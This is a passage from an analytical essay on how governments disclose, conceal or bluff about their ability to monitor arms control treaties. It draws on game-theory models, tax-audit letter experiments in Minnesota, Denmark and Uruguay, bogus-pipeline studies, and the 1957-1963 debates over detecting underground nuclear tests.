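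The conditions transfer well to treaty monitoring. Interception of missile test signals meets the second one poorly, because the side testing the missiles can encrypt them, as the Soviet Union did in the 1970s. A satellite that photographs missile silos does better, because moving or burying a silo is slow and expensive. Treaty monitoring differs, though, in how long the capability has to last. Long argues that a state gains little by revealing a capability in a crisis, since the rival can back down, repair its weakness and return two years later. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) raises similar doubts about revealing capabilities in a crisis, at least under present American planning. In peacetime, Long thinks, a state can lock in a political gain before the secret loses its value. A signed treaty looks like such a gain, but the sensors that monitor it must keep working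 for as long as it is in force.

*Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange of letters about the article, adds the danger that technology spreads. This is clearly a drawback of disclosing weapons, since a rival that learns what is possible may build the same thing. It is less clearly a drawback of disclosing monitoring technology, because a rival that copies a good reconnaissance satellite can better check compliance for itself and so may be more willing to stay in the treaty.

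Naming a violation is a narrower kind of proof of monitoring capability. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about it. Green and Long think the decision to release them was easy because the intercepts were useful but far from unique, and because the Soviet air defence forces were powerful enough within the Soviet system to resist a costly overhaul of their procedures.

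One confirmed detection can shift a rival's beliefs a great deal. In the example above, strong sensors are ten times as likely as weak ones to catch a given violation. A state that thought strong sensors 20 per cent likely, and then saw the government expose a violation, should raise that estimate to 71 per cent. It would then expect a detection probability of 0.37 next time and would comply. This holds only if the exposure came from the sensors. An exposure that came from a defector or a lucky tip is little guide to the next case, and a government will be tempted not to reveal whether its sensors were responsible.

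*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites research on a "disclosure dilemma", in which a state that publishes proof of cheating may weaken other states' reasons to comply or damage its own ability to detect the next violation.

### Showing the effect and hiding the method

The choice between secrecy and proof is less stark if a state can show what its equipment does without showing how. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, recommends that a navy convince others that it can hit ships at a given distance while withholding the technical data. Green and Long's own example is stealth aircraft. They write that in the 1980s the United States let Moscow learn that stealth worked while apparently feeding it false details of the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Much of this account rests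 on later claims by participants, and the apparent lack of a Soviet counter may owe less to the deception than to the difficulty of the engineering.

A monitoring agency could do something similar by publishing the dates and places of the events it detected without describing its instruments. This would still reveal a good deal, because a rival that knows everything it did last year can compare its own record with the published one and see which events the agency missed.

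Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, a study for an American defence think tank, proposes five questions for deciding what to reveal:

- How much does the rival think the capability matters?
- How will its bureaucracy react?
- How fast can it find a counter?
- How much effort will that take?
- How soon can the revealing state take its own next step?

Mahnken also goes further than Green and Long, suggesting that a state might bluff by hinting at capabilities it does not have, to undermine a rival's confidence and strengthen deterrence.

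His main example of a bluff is the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of American missile defence tests in 1983 and 1984. The directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close enough, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth test, officials removed the explosive but lit up the target so that the interceptor's infrared sensors could find it more easily, and the interceptor hit. The Pentagon abandoned the deception because it could hardly present the system as reliable after the misses, found the secret awkward to manage, and feared that discovery would damage the general belief in American technical superiority. Although the episode concerned a weapon rather than a monitoring system, it is a rare case in which the intent to deceive is on record. It also shows that a determined state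 can rig a demonstration, so rivals should not treat one as complete proof.

Mahnken adds that Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously. His evidence, chiefly the recollections of the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, concerns President Reagan's announcement of the programme and American technology in general. It does not isolate any effect of the rigged test.

More importantly, his aims differ from those of arms control. He counts it as a benefit when a disclosure makes a rival spend money on countermeasures, and he notes that the Soviet Union raised its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year after the United States deployed stealth aircraft. A treaty partner should want to avoid such a reaction, because the money would go into concealment.

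Secrecy also causes problems inside government. Green and Long describe war games in which most players lack clearance for the most secret systems and have to trust that they work, a practice one organiser called "magic pixie dust". Holmes warns that a system nobody may practise with is likely to disappoint when somebody needs it. Both points apply to analysts who have to judge a secret sensor's alarms.

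### Seeing enough without seeing too much

The discussion so far has covered only whether a rival that has signed an agreement will comply. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman study whether it will sign at all. They ask why states so seldom agree to limit arms when an agreement would save both sides money, and they conclude that the reason is monitoring.

In their model one state may arm in secret while another watches. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given round, k its cost, and τ the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheater gains by becoming armed, compared with getting caught, and S is the value that the deal creates and that the cheater may forfeit. If the rounds are short enough to ignore the discounting of future gains, a deal can hold when

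[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The bracket on the left is the chance that the arming comes to light, either because it succeeds and becomes visible to everyone or because the watcher detects it first. With S at 10, G at 40, k at 1 and λ at 0.1, the chance of detection in each round must reach about 0.22. If the cheater could arm twice as fast, with λ at 0.2, that chance would have to reach 0.625.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. When satellites and spies alone can meet it, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the monitored state has to let inspectors in, and a security requirement applies as well. Inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also learn where the guards stand and which units are short of ammunition. If they learn too much, the watching state gains more by exploiting the knowledge than by keeping the deal. The monitored state foresees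 this and refuses. Without this side effect of inspections, a deal would always be possible in the model, and monitoring would never need to be perfect.

The history that Coe and Vaynman collect fits this argument quite well. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since the ships took years to build in plain view. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed such inspections partly because it did not want anyone to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. Coe and Vaynman show convincingly that officials worried about the trade-off. It is harder to show that this worry,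 rather than hostility or domestic politics, caused any particular negotiation to fail.

Everyone in their model knows how good the monitoring is, so nobody can bluff. Where bluffing is possible, it can prevent an agreement if better detection also means seeing more of the other side's secrets. Suppose a deal needs a detection probability of at least 0.2, and the monitored state will tolerate at most 0.4 before it fears for its security. A government whose true figure is 0.25 could get an agreement by being honest. If it claims 0.5 and the other side believes it, the other side rejects a treaty that the real sensors were good enough to enforce.

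How much this matters depends on the instrument. Foreign satellites can observe a state whether or not it signs, so boasts about them give it little reason to refuse, unless the treaty would also stop it from hiding things. Inspectors and on-site equipment, however, require its consent. For the missile treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor for a Soviet factory that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Moscow had to believe both that the sensor could identify banned missiles and that it could not reveal those details. A government with a record of exaggerating what its instruments can do will find it harder to convince others of their limits.

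According to *Dual Use Deception*, detecting a military technology requires more intrusive monitoring when it looks like its civilian counterpart. That monitoring exposes more secrets when the technology is also closely integrated with other military and economic activity. An exaggerated claim about detection would do the most damage where both conditions hold.

Refusal can itself cause a crisis. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the security service that protected Saddam Hussein. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on Gregory Koblentz, Saddam feared that the inspections would help American efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had indeed penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq had none by then, and the misreading contributed to the 2003 invasion. Saddam's fear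 had a real basis, but a state that only imagined such spying could behave the same way and look just as guilty.

### What carries over from ambiguity about weapons

Most formal work on strategic ambiguity is about weapons. In a 1992 model by Joel Sobel, weak countries benefit when nobody knows how strong they are, because doubt deters attackers. Strong countries dislike the ambiguity because it stops them from taking advantage of the weak. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), the weak country chooses whether to arm.

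In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small country can invest in advanced weapons, but the investment may fail. A big power learns the result only if the small country admits inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always attacks, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small country is probably unarmed. If the small country always reveals the truth, opportunists will attack it when it is unarmed, so it tries to arm. If it reveals nothing, doubt gives it some protection and less reason to arm. When weapons are fairly expensive, every type of big power can therefore be better off not knowing. When they are very expensive, the small country would not arm even under full disclosure, so inspections do no harm. When they are cheap, it will probably arm whatever happens, and opportunists at least would rather know.

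Doubt about monitoring capability has a protective effect through the same mechanism that shelters the weak government in the model when q is above one third. It also leads to the same kind of mistake. Some opportunists in the model attack a country that turns out to be armed, and a state facing silence about monitoring may cheat against strong sensors and get caught.

Ambiguity discourages the small country from building weapons, which everyone else prefers. In the same way, it would discourage a government from paying for good sensors, because a rival that complies out of doubt will comply whether or not the sensors exist. If rivals expected governments to save money this way, q would drift down towards one third, and some rivals would start to cheat. A government that stays silent can deter rivals for a while because of its past spending, but it has little reason to keep spending.

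Unravelling fails in the model because a small country that reveals its weapons might look reckless enough to share them with terrorists, and so invite the attack it wanted to prevent. The same may apply to monitoring, since a government that revealed a very good satellite might look as if it were choosing targets for a first strike.

Two parts of the model do not transfer easily to claims about detection. First, its inspectors are infallible and public, whereas no neutral body certifies a spy satellite's detection rate. Second, in one version the big power can usefully send a tough or conciliatory message that any type could send freely, because its types want different things. Opportunists want information and so demand inspections, while doves and hawks mainly want the small country to stay unarmed. Governments with strong and weak monitoring both want their rival to comply, so both would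 boast of their ability to detect violations. An admission of weakness is usually easier to believe than a boast because it hurts a government that wants compliance, although opponents of a treaty also have a motive to make one.

Baliga and Sjöström open with Saddam Hussein, who reportedly refused to dispel doubts about his weapons because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. Coe and Vaynman reject this reading, citing Koblentz's finding that no evidence supports the story that Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran and that ample evidence contradicts it. The logic of Baliga and Sjöström's model does not depend on the Iraq case, but the model's best-known illustration may not be an example of strategic ambiguity.

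### Hidden defences and speed traps

Researchers have studied a similar question about guards and barriers against terrorism. Bier (2023) reports a model in which a defender divides resources among targets and does better by making the division public. *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) lets the defender release correct information, false information or none. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker-defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) explains that, in this literature, openness tends to be better for the defender when the attacker already knows everything else about it, but secrecy or deception can be better when the defender has private information, for example about its costs or how effective its defences are.

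A treaty monitor has private information, so these models allow for bluffing, but they do not show that it generally benefits the bluffer. They also differ from arms control in an important way, since a defender who fools an attacker does not have to preserve an agreement or get a legislature to ratify it.

Announcing where enforcement will happen is a different choice from boasting about how good it is. The economist Edward Lazear studied the first choice in a 2006 article, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. He argues that if police are scarce, they should announce which roads they patrol, because drivers will at least slow down there. If police are plentiful or fines are heavy, they should keep the locations secret, because drivers will then slow down everywhere. The same reasoning applies to inspectors. Suppose they can visit one site in ten, a visit always uncovers a violation,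 and a detection probability of 0.2 is needed to deter one. If they pick the site at random from all ten and keep the choice secret, the probability at each is 0.1, which deters nobody. If they announce that they will pick at random from only four, the probability at each of those four is 0.25, which is enough to deter violations there. With enough staff to visit three sites, secret visits would give a probability of 0.3 at every site and deter violations at all ten.

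Repetition makes ambiguity harder to sustain. Zhuang and colleagues note that real attackers often probe a system before attacking, but find that secrecy and deception can still be worthwhile over several rounds. In the earlier example, a state that puts the chance of strong sensors at 0.4 complies. If it risks one small violation and gets no response, it should lower that chance to about 0.26. The detection probability it expects then falls from 0.23 to 0.17, which gives it reason to cheat on a larger scale. This reasoning works only if the state takes silence to mean that nobody noticed. A government that sometimes keeps a detection secret to protect its sensors, much as the United States at first concealed what its KH-11 satellite could photograph, prevents the violator from knowing whether it was noticed, but at the price of not responding to the violation.

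## Experiments on people who are told they may be caught

In the models so far, a violator estimates the chance of detection and weighs it against the stakes. Researchers cannot test this assumption on governments by assigning treaties and monitoring systems at random, but they can run such tests on taxpayers, drivers and students. A letter from a tax authority is the closest equivalent to a government's claim about its sensors. Some people receive a letter that mentions audits, others receive a neutral letter or none, and the authority's records show who pays more afterwards.

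### Letters about tax audits

In 1995 a letter warned 1,724 randomly selected Minnesota taxpayers that their next returns would be "closely examined". Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, compared them with a control group that received no letter. Low- and middle-income recipients increased their tax payments, and the response was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade. Among those who had no self-employment or farm income and did not pay estimated tax, the difference from the control group was too small to distinguish from chance.

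High-income recipients did the opposite, and the tax they reported fell sharply compared with the control group. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation, which would give someone who knows an audit is coming a reason to open with a low offer. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

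*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses a larger experiment run by the Danish tax authority. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 income tax filers and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Both the earlier audits and the letters increased self-reported income, but neither changed the income that employers and other third parties had already reported to the authority. According to the working-paper version, the evasion rate was 0.3 per cent on income reported by third parties and 37 per cent on self-reported income.

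Claims about monitoring probably have the same limit. Boasting about satellites can do little to protect a ban on new missile silos if the other side already knows that satellites can see silos. A claim about monitoring could matter more for activity that a state thinks it can hide, such as work inside an existing factory.

*Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2017) reports the most informative of these experiments. The researchers worked with Uruguay's national tax authority, which sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in 2015. Every firm received a letter, so the researchers could separate the effect of the message from the effect of hearing from the tax authority. One version gave the probability that the authority would audit that year's tax return within three years, along with the usual penalty. Over the next twelve months, firms that received this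 version paid 7.0 per cent more value added tax than firms that received a neutral letter. Firms in Uruguay evade an estimated 26 per cent of this tax, so the increase is equivalent to cutting evasion by roughly a quarter.

Another version told firms that evading tax doubles their chance of an audit, and it raised payments by 7.1 per cent. A third, which did not mention audits, listed the schools, patrol cars and doctors' hours that the country could afford if people evaded less, and it raised payments by 5.1 per cent in the first year. Much of the early response to an audit letter may therefore be a response to any pointed message from the authority, although the third letter's effect had vanished by the second year.

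### Whether the number matters

Bérgolo and colleagues also tested whether firms respond to the stated probability itself. They needed to vary the audit rate quoted in the letters, but the letters had to be truthful. For each firm, they therefore drew a random sample of fifty similar firms and quoted the audit rate in that sample. Because the samples were small, the quoted rates ranged from 2 to 25 per cent, although the true average was about 12 per cent.

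Firms that read 25 per cent did not pay more than those that read 2 per cent, though they should have if they were weighing costs and benefits. Each extra percentage point in the letter changed payments by about −0.06 per cent, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 0.4 per cent. The researchers' preferred version of the standard economic model of tax evasion predicted an increase of about 4.5 per cent per point.

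A second test used about 4,000 firms that the authority had already identified as high risk. The authority told half of them that they had a 25 per cent chance of an audit in the following year and the other half that they had a 50 per cent chance, and it committed itself to auditing at those rates. Payments did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the best estimate was that the 50 per cent group paid about 5 per cent more, which is close to the whole effect of an audit letter in the main experiment. The test therefore rules out the very large response that the standard model predicts, but not a moderate one.

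Nine months after the letters went out, the authority surveyed some of the firms. Those that had received no information about audits put their chance of being audited at 41 per cent on average, more than three times the true figure. Those that had received the audit statistics put it at 35 per cent. The letter seems to have lowered firms' estimates of that chance while raising what they paid. Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that mentioning audits frightens people into compliance and that they largely ignore the odds.

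The survey has weaknesses. Only about a quarter of the invited firms responded, and two in five of those without audit information answered exactly 50 per cent, which may mean they didn't know. Firms that had started to pay honestly may also have expected fewer audits as a result. But the finding that payments did not depend on the quoted rate comes from tax records, not the survey.

A firm that evades 100 pesos keeps them if it is not audited, and repays them with a penalty of about 31 pesos if it is. By the threshold formula, deterrence would then require a detection probability of 100/131, or about 76 per cent. The real chance was 12 per cent, and even the chance firms imagined was only 41 per cent, so a firm that cared only about expected profit would have evaded everything it could. The firms still paid most of the tax, which expected audit penalties alone cannot explain. Conscience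 and fear of informers may each be part of the reason.

If governments behaved in the same way, the details of a claim about monitoring would hardly matter. A state that said it would "probably" catch violations would deter them as well as one that published a carefully measured 70 per cent chance. Laboratory evidence suggests, however, that people can respond to the odds. Bérgolo and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by James Alm and others in which students evaded less tax as audit and penalty rates rose, although the effect was smaller than the standard model predicts. The students owed less than ten dollars each, while the Uruguayan firms paid an average of $11,800 a year, so higher stakes did not make people more calculating. It may matter more that the students made the same decision repeatedly with the odds in front of them. An intelligence agency assessing a rival's satellites is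 more like those students than like a shopkeeper who receives a letter from the tax office.

### When the odds are vague

Strategic ambiguity leaves the other side not knowing exactly how likely it is to be caught. Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, tested how people respond to this with 44 undergraduates in Jerusalem. Each student started with 40 shekels, then worth about eight dollars. In each of 27 rounds, they could keep that sum or take another 30 and risk being caught and fined. Two rounds chosen at random determined how much each student received.

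In some rounds the students knew the exact chance of being caught. In others they knew it was one of two equally likely figures, such as 5 or 15 per cent. In the vaguest rounds they knew the two figures but not how likely each was. The table shows how many of the 44 students took the extra money when the fine was fixed. The threshold column gives the result of the deterrence formula for each case.

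| Average chance of being caught | Threshold for deterrence | Exact odds | Two figures, equally likely | Two figures, likelihood unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 37 | 30 | 32 |
| 30% | 60% | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| 50% | 67% | 14 | 6 | 5 |

Taking the money was always the better bet on average, because the chance of being caught was below the break-even point in every row. But the students took it only 57 per cent of the time when they knew the exact odds, and 39 per cent of the time in the vaguest rounds. When the size of the fine was equally vague, the figure fell to 23 per cent. One of the three researchers had predicted the reverse, because earlier work suggested that people who face losses prefer to gamble. The students also responded strongly to the level of risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore the odds.

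Most of the deterrent effect came from replacing one known figure with two possible ones. Also hiding the likelihood of each figure added little, and that extra effect was only marginally significant. Real strategic ambiguity resembles the vaguest rounds, but a government may get most of the benefit from a statement such as "our detection rate is somewhere between 20 and 40 per cent", which is close to accurate disclosure.

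In *On ambiguity in perceptions of risk*, Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues used survey data, rather than a laboratory experiment, to study whether uncertainty about the risk of punishment in itself discourages crime. They found some evidence that it does when people think the chance of being caught is low. When people think it is high, a clear risk deters more than a vague one. The Jerusalem results do not show this reversal, as vagueness had its smallest effect in the 10 per cent row and a larger one at 50 per cent. The studies measured different things, though, and the students never faced odds above 60 per cent. Barnum and Nagin, two criminologists who have continued this work, write that it remains unclear how, and how much, ambiguity influences real decisions to break the law.

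If the survey pattern held for states, governments would benefit from being vague about poor sensors and open about excellent ones. Rivals who understood this would treat vagueness as a sign of weakness, as in the earlier example where strong governments expose weak ones by proving their capability. The students in Jerusalem had no reason to draw this conclusion, because the experimenters' vagueness was part of the design and carried no information about the odds.

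### False claims of detection

The Uruguayan letters were truthful by design, so they show how people respond to a warning, not whether a bluff would work. Psychologists have tested a real bluff in the "bogus pipeline" experiments, which Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced in 1971. Experimenters attach participants to an impressive machine, falsely tell them that it can read their true attitudes, and then ask about topics on which people tend to be less than honest, such as prejudice. Neal Roese and David Jamieson pooled two decades of these experiments in a 1993 meta-analysis and concluded that people attached to the machine give less flattering and probably more honest answers.

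Experimenters make the machine believable with a staged demonstration rather than relying on their word. In the original procedure, they secretly obtain some of a participant's answers beforehand, then have the machine appear to detect them. The directors of the American missile defence test planned something similar when they considered blowing up a target that their interceptor had missed.

Experimenters who bluff also have several advantages that a government would lack. The participant cannot inspect the machine, encounters it once, and usually risks only embarrassment. Participants don't have months to study how such a machine could work or the money to recruit an experimenter as a spy. A participant who saw through the bluff would give the usual polite answers, whereas a state that sees through a claim about detection may secretly build weapons.

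### How long the effect lasts

A treaty may run for decades, but most experiments last a year or two. In Uruguay the effect of the audit statistics was half as large in the second year and no longer statistically significant. Bérgolo and colleagues note that the effects of a similar letter, in a 2015 study by Dina Pomeranz, had largely vanished after 18 months. In a 1990 review of 18 police crackdowns, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman found that most seemed to deter offences at first, but the effect usually faded, sometimes while the extra police were still on the streets. One likely reason is that offenders overestimate the risk at first and correct their estimate as they watch what happens.

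Actually being caught has a longer effect. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2020) uses speed camera records for more than a million cars. One of its methods compares drivers just above the speed that triggers a ticket with otherwise similar drivers just below it. After a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and the rate of reoffending by 70 per cent, and drivers showed no sign of returning to their old habits. Larger fines added little. The Uruguayan survey is consistent with this, since firms that the authority had audited in the past three years put the chance of another audit at 64 per cent, compared with 38 per cent among the rest. However, that comparison includes only about 14 audited firms.

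An inspection that finds little can encourage cheating. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied the share of undeclared income that an audit uncovered in a laboratory tax game. People became more honest after effective audits and less honest after ineffective ones. A taxpayer whose audit misses most of the hidden income learns that the auditors are poor at finding it.

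This is the most worrying experimental result for a government that bluffs about monitoring. A bluff has an initial advantage because people tend to overestimate the risk of detection. But the government needs real detections to sustain that belief, and weak sensors produce few of them. On-site inspections could even weaken the belief faster, because a state that watches inspectors walk past something it has hidden learns more from that than from any number of announcements.

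### From taxpayers to governments

All these experiments study people who decide for themselves or for a small business. The Uruguayan researchers left the largest firms out of their sample, partly because a letter might never reach the person who makes tax decisions. In a government, a claim about detection passes through even more people. Intelligence analysts, weapons designers and military staffs see it before a leader does, and each group has time to check it and its own reasons to believe or dismiss it. The Minnesota group that most resembles a government, people with high incomes and probably professional advisers, responded to the warning by reporting less.

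The threat of being caught may frighten a president as well as a shopkeeper. A leader who pictures the other side's ambassador holding up satellite photographs at the United Nations might not ask whether the chance is 10 or 30 per cent. The experiments offer no direct evidence about this, and it probably depends on who in the government makes the decision and how much staff work comes first. A violation that needs years of spending and thousands of workers gives a government many more opportunities to weigh the odds than a shopkeeper has when filing a tax return.

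Innocent taxpayers also behave differently from compliant states. A taxpayer who resents a threatening letter still has to file a return next year, but a state that objects to a rival's monitoring claims can refuse to sign a treaty, withdraw from one, or spend more on concealment. The letter experiments measure how much tax people pay, so they bear on the first measure of stability, fewer violations. They provide almost no evidence about false accusations or whether anyone would choose to stay in the agreement.

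## Claims about detecting nuclear tests, from 1957 to 2026

The record of nuclear testing shows how claims about detection affect a bargain between rivals, which the tax letters could not show. From 1957 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on nuclear tests, and they argued most about underground explosions. A test in the open air releases radioactive debris that drifts abroad, but a deep underground test may release none, leaving a foreign government with only a faint tremor that can look much like a small earthquake.

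### Rainier

The United States fired its first deep underground nuclear test, code-named Rainier, in Nevada on 19 September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons of TNT. In early March 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that developed American nuclear weapons, reported that the farthest stations to record the shot were in Los Angeles, about 250 miles away. Dennis Myers quotes the report in his Pahrump Valley Times column *A great reporter once trapped the federal government* (2019).

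That was false. Stations out to about 650 miles recorded Rainier, according to the main scholarly history of the talks, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), which cites Senate testimony by the AEC's own chairman, Lewis Strauss. Two more distant stations also recorded it, the farther one at Fairbanks, Alaska, about 2,350 miles from the test site.

I. F. Stone, who wrote and published his own newsletter, exposed the error. As Myers tells it in the Reno News & Review, Stone remembered short newspaper items in which seismologists in Toronto, Rome and Tokyo reported the test. He drove to the Coast and Geodetic Survey, a government office with a seismology laboratory, and its staff gave him a list of 19 stations that had recorded Rainier, including Fairbanks and one in Arkansas 1,240 miles away. The AEC issued a correction a day later, in wording so obscure that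 few newspapers noticed. The Survey's staff doubted the overseas reports, and Jacobson and Stein also give Fairbanks as the farthest station, so Myers is probably wrong that laboratories on the other side of the planet detected the test.

The AEC had a motive for understating the range, because its leaders opposed a test ban separate from other disarmament measures. Days before the report appeared, Harold Stassen, until recently President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that 11 or 12 stations on Soviet soil could police a ban. Myers calls the 250-mile figure a lie, while the AEC called it inadvertent. The agency backed down quickly when Stone challenged it, and Myers cites no document that shows who chose the number or why. The AEC clearly understated the range, but there is no proof that it was bluffing. Stassen, in turn, overstated the range. By Myers's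 account, he testified that every seismic instrument within a thousand miles had recorded Rainier.

The government had announced the test in advance so that seismologists could look for its signal. Jacobson and Stein think it debatable whether anyone at Fairbanks, Alaska, would otherwise have noticed the signal or told it from a minor earthquake. It is much easier to find a signal when you know the time of the explosion than to notice an explosion that someone is trying to hide. An accurate statement in 1958 would have given the longer distance and included this caveat.

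Myers argues that the false figure destroyed a test ban agreement, but the dates fit poorly with that. On 28 April 1958 Eisenhower proposed technical talks tied to a halt in testing, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, barely ten weeks after the AEC's report.

### What Washington knew

The government's secret estimate was much franker. In *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, Lay (1958) announced a study by a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe for the National Security Council, the president's main forum on defence. The panel included a general from the Atomic Energy Commission and scientists from the weapons laboratories, and all of them agreed to the report.

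The panel estimated that the existing ring of US monitoring stations around the Soviet Union could detect and identify 90 to 100 per cent of explosions of 10 kilotons or more near the ground or in the air, but only 30 per cent of those as small as 3 kilotons. The stations would almost certainly detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more, but could not identify them as nuclear. Detecting explosions down to 1 kiloton would take about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China, as well as flights to sample the air. Even then, inspectors would have to investigate about 300 unidentified underground disturbances a year, or 35 if the government cared only about explosions of 5 kilotons or more.

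Each of those 300 disturbances was a possible false alarm, so deciding the smallest test worth catching mattered more than any property of the instruments. The administration never decided this, which Jacobson and Stein think largely explains why public estimates of the stations needed on Soviet soil varied so much. One professor said ten, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said more than 24, and the seismologist Frank Press warned that even a hundred might miss some tests of 2 kilotons or more. They had different tests in mind, so their estimates could differ without anyone bluffing.

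### The Geneva experts

In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. Neither side would reveal how well its own detection system worked. Soviet scientists argued mainly from theory, and Western ones used data that was already fairly public.

Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, broke this pattern once. To support an argument late in the conference, he announced that the Soviet Union had detected 32 explosions in that summer's American tests in the Pacific, and gave the time of each. The AEC had announced only 14. The American task force had planned 32, but two had failed to go off. The Western scientists concluded that Moscow had obtained its list some other way, possibly by listening to American radio traffic from ships near the test area.

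This is the closest the test ban talks came to an exposed bluff. Fedorov offered the list as proof of what detection instruments could do, but it cannot have come from those instruments. He may not have known that, since an intelligence service could have given him the times without explaining where they came from. The demonstration did not help his case and may have alerted the Americans to a leak.

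The experts nevertheless agreed on a plan for about 180 control posts around the world. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* lists the detection methods they chose: sound waves, radioactive debris, seismic waves and radio signals. They declared that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, but acknowledged that it would be relatively ineffective against underground tests of 1 to 5 kilotons. Their data on such tests came from only one explosion, Rainier.

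### Two readings of the same tests

That October the United States conducted more underground tests, five of which produced strong seismic signals. American seismologists concluded that small explosions were considerably harder to detect and identify than the Geneva experts had thought, and in January 1959 the US government presented this to the Soviets. Time magazine reported that Washington had regretted its 180-station offer ever since, while the Soviet negotiators stuck to the plan and refused for months to hear the new evidence.

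Scientists from both sides met again at the end of 1959 to go over the data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, follows their argument through the verbatim records. The crux was the relation between the yield of an explosion, Y, in kilotons, and its seismic magnitude, M, the scale used for earthquakes. The Americans fitted the data with

M = 3.65 + log Y,

and the Soviet scientists with

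M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

The two formulas nearly agree for large explosions and part company for small ones, which a cheater would be more likely to try.

| Yield | Magnitude, American formula | Magnitude, Soviet formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 |

Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so a small difference in magnitude changes how many earthquakes a test could be mistaken for. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the figure at 25,000 and the Soviet scientists at 3,000.

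The Soviet scientists reached their formula by leaving out the smaller explosions and recalculating some magnitudes. They also wanted to discard readings from two Californian stations and from a band of distances that they considered unreliable. The Americans kept all the data, and their statistician, John Tukey, told the Soviet side that almost any other statistician would find its method very peculiar. The delegations also disagreed about whether the American seismograph met the 1958 specifications. Every scientist sided with his own country on every disputed point.

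The Americans also presented a theory, developed at the RAND Corporation at the suggestion of the physicist Edward Teller, that an explosion inside a large underground cavity would send out a much weaker signal. Soviet scientists answered that a cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal. Fedorov had some reason to be suspicious, because Teller and Albert Latter, one of the theory's main authors, both opposed a test ban. But Bethe, who wanted a ban, defended the theory alongside Latter even though it weakened the case for one, which is good evidence that the Americans were not simply inventing obstacles. A small American test in 1966 confirmed that a cavity weakens the signal, though by less than the theory's highest estimate.

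### Whether Moscow believed its own claim

From 1958, Khrushchev maintained that each country's existing instruments were enough to police a test ban without international controls. At times he accepted some controls in principle, but in November 1961 the Soviet Union again insisted on national systems alone. The claim could have been a bluff, a sincere belief, or a reason to keep foreigners out.

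Barth found no sign in the official records that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. Some evidence also began to support those arguments. Gnome, an American underground test in 1961, registered as far away as Sweden and contradicted American predictions about how signals travel through different kinds of ground. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reported that by March 1963 American researchers had found only a third to a half as many earthquakes of a given strength in the Soviet Union as they had expected, and could detect much smaller events than before from several thousand kilometres away.

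None of this showed that distant instruments could tell every small test from an earthquake, and the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin was somewhat less positive about underground tests than about others. Moscow's conduct also suggests that it was protecting secrets. Its delegates complained that inspectors would collect information for targeting. When Khrushchev offered to admit a few inspectors, he wanted their aircraft windows screened and cameras banned. The Soviet side repeatedly refused to discuss how inspections would work until the West agreed on how many there would be.

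The Soviet claim that inspections were unnecessary may also have been truer for Moscow, which could draw on American openness, than for Washington. Soviet officials most likely believed an optimistic technical case that suited them, and pressed it mainly to keep inspectors out. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Edmund Muskie said in 1973 that the Russians still called inspections unnecessary, although they had at times agreed to a limited number.

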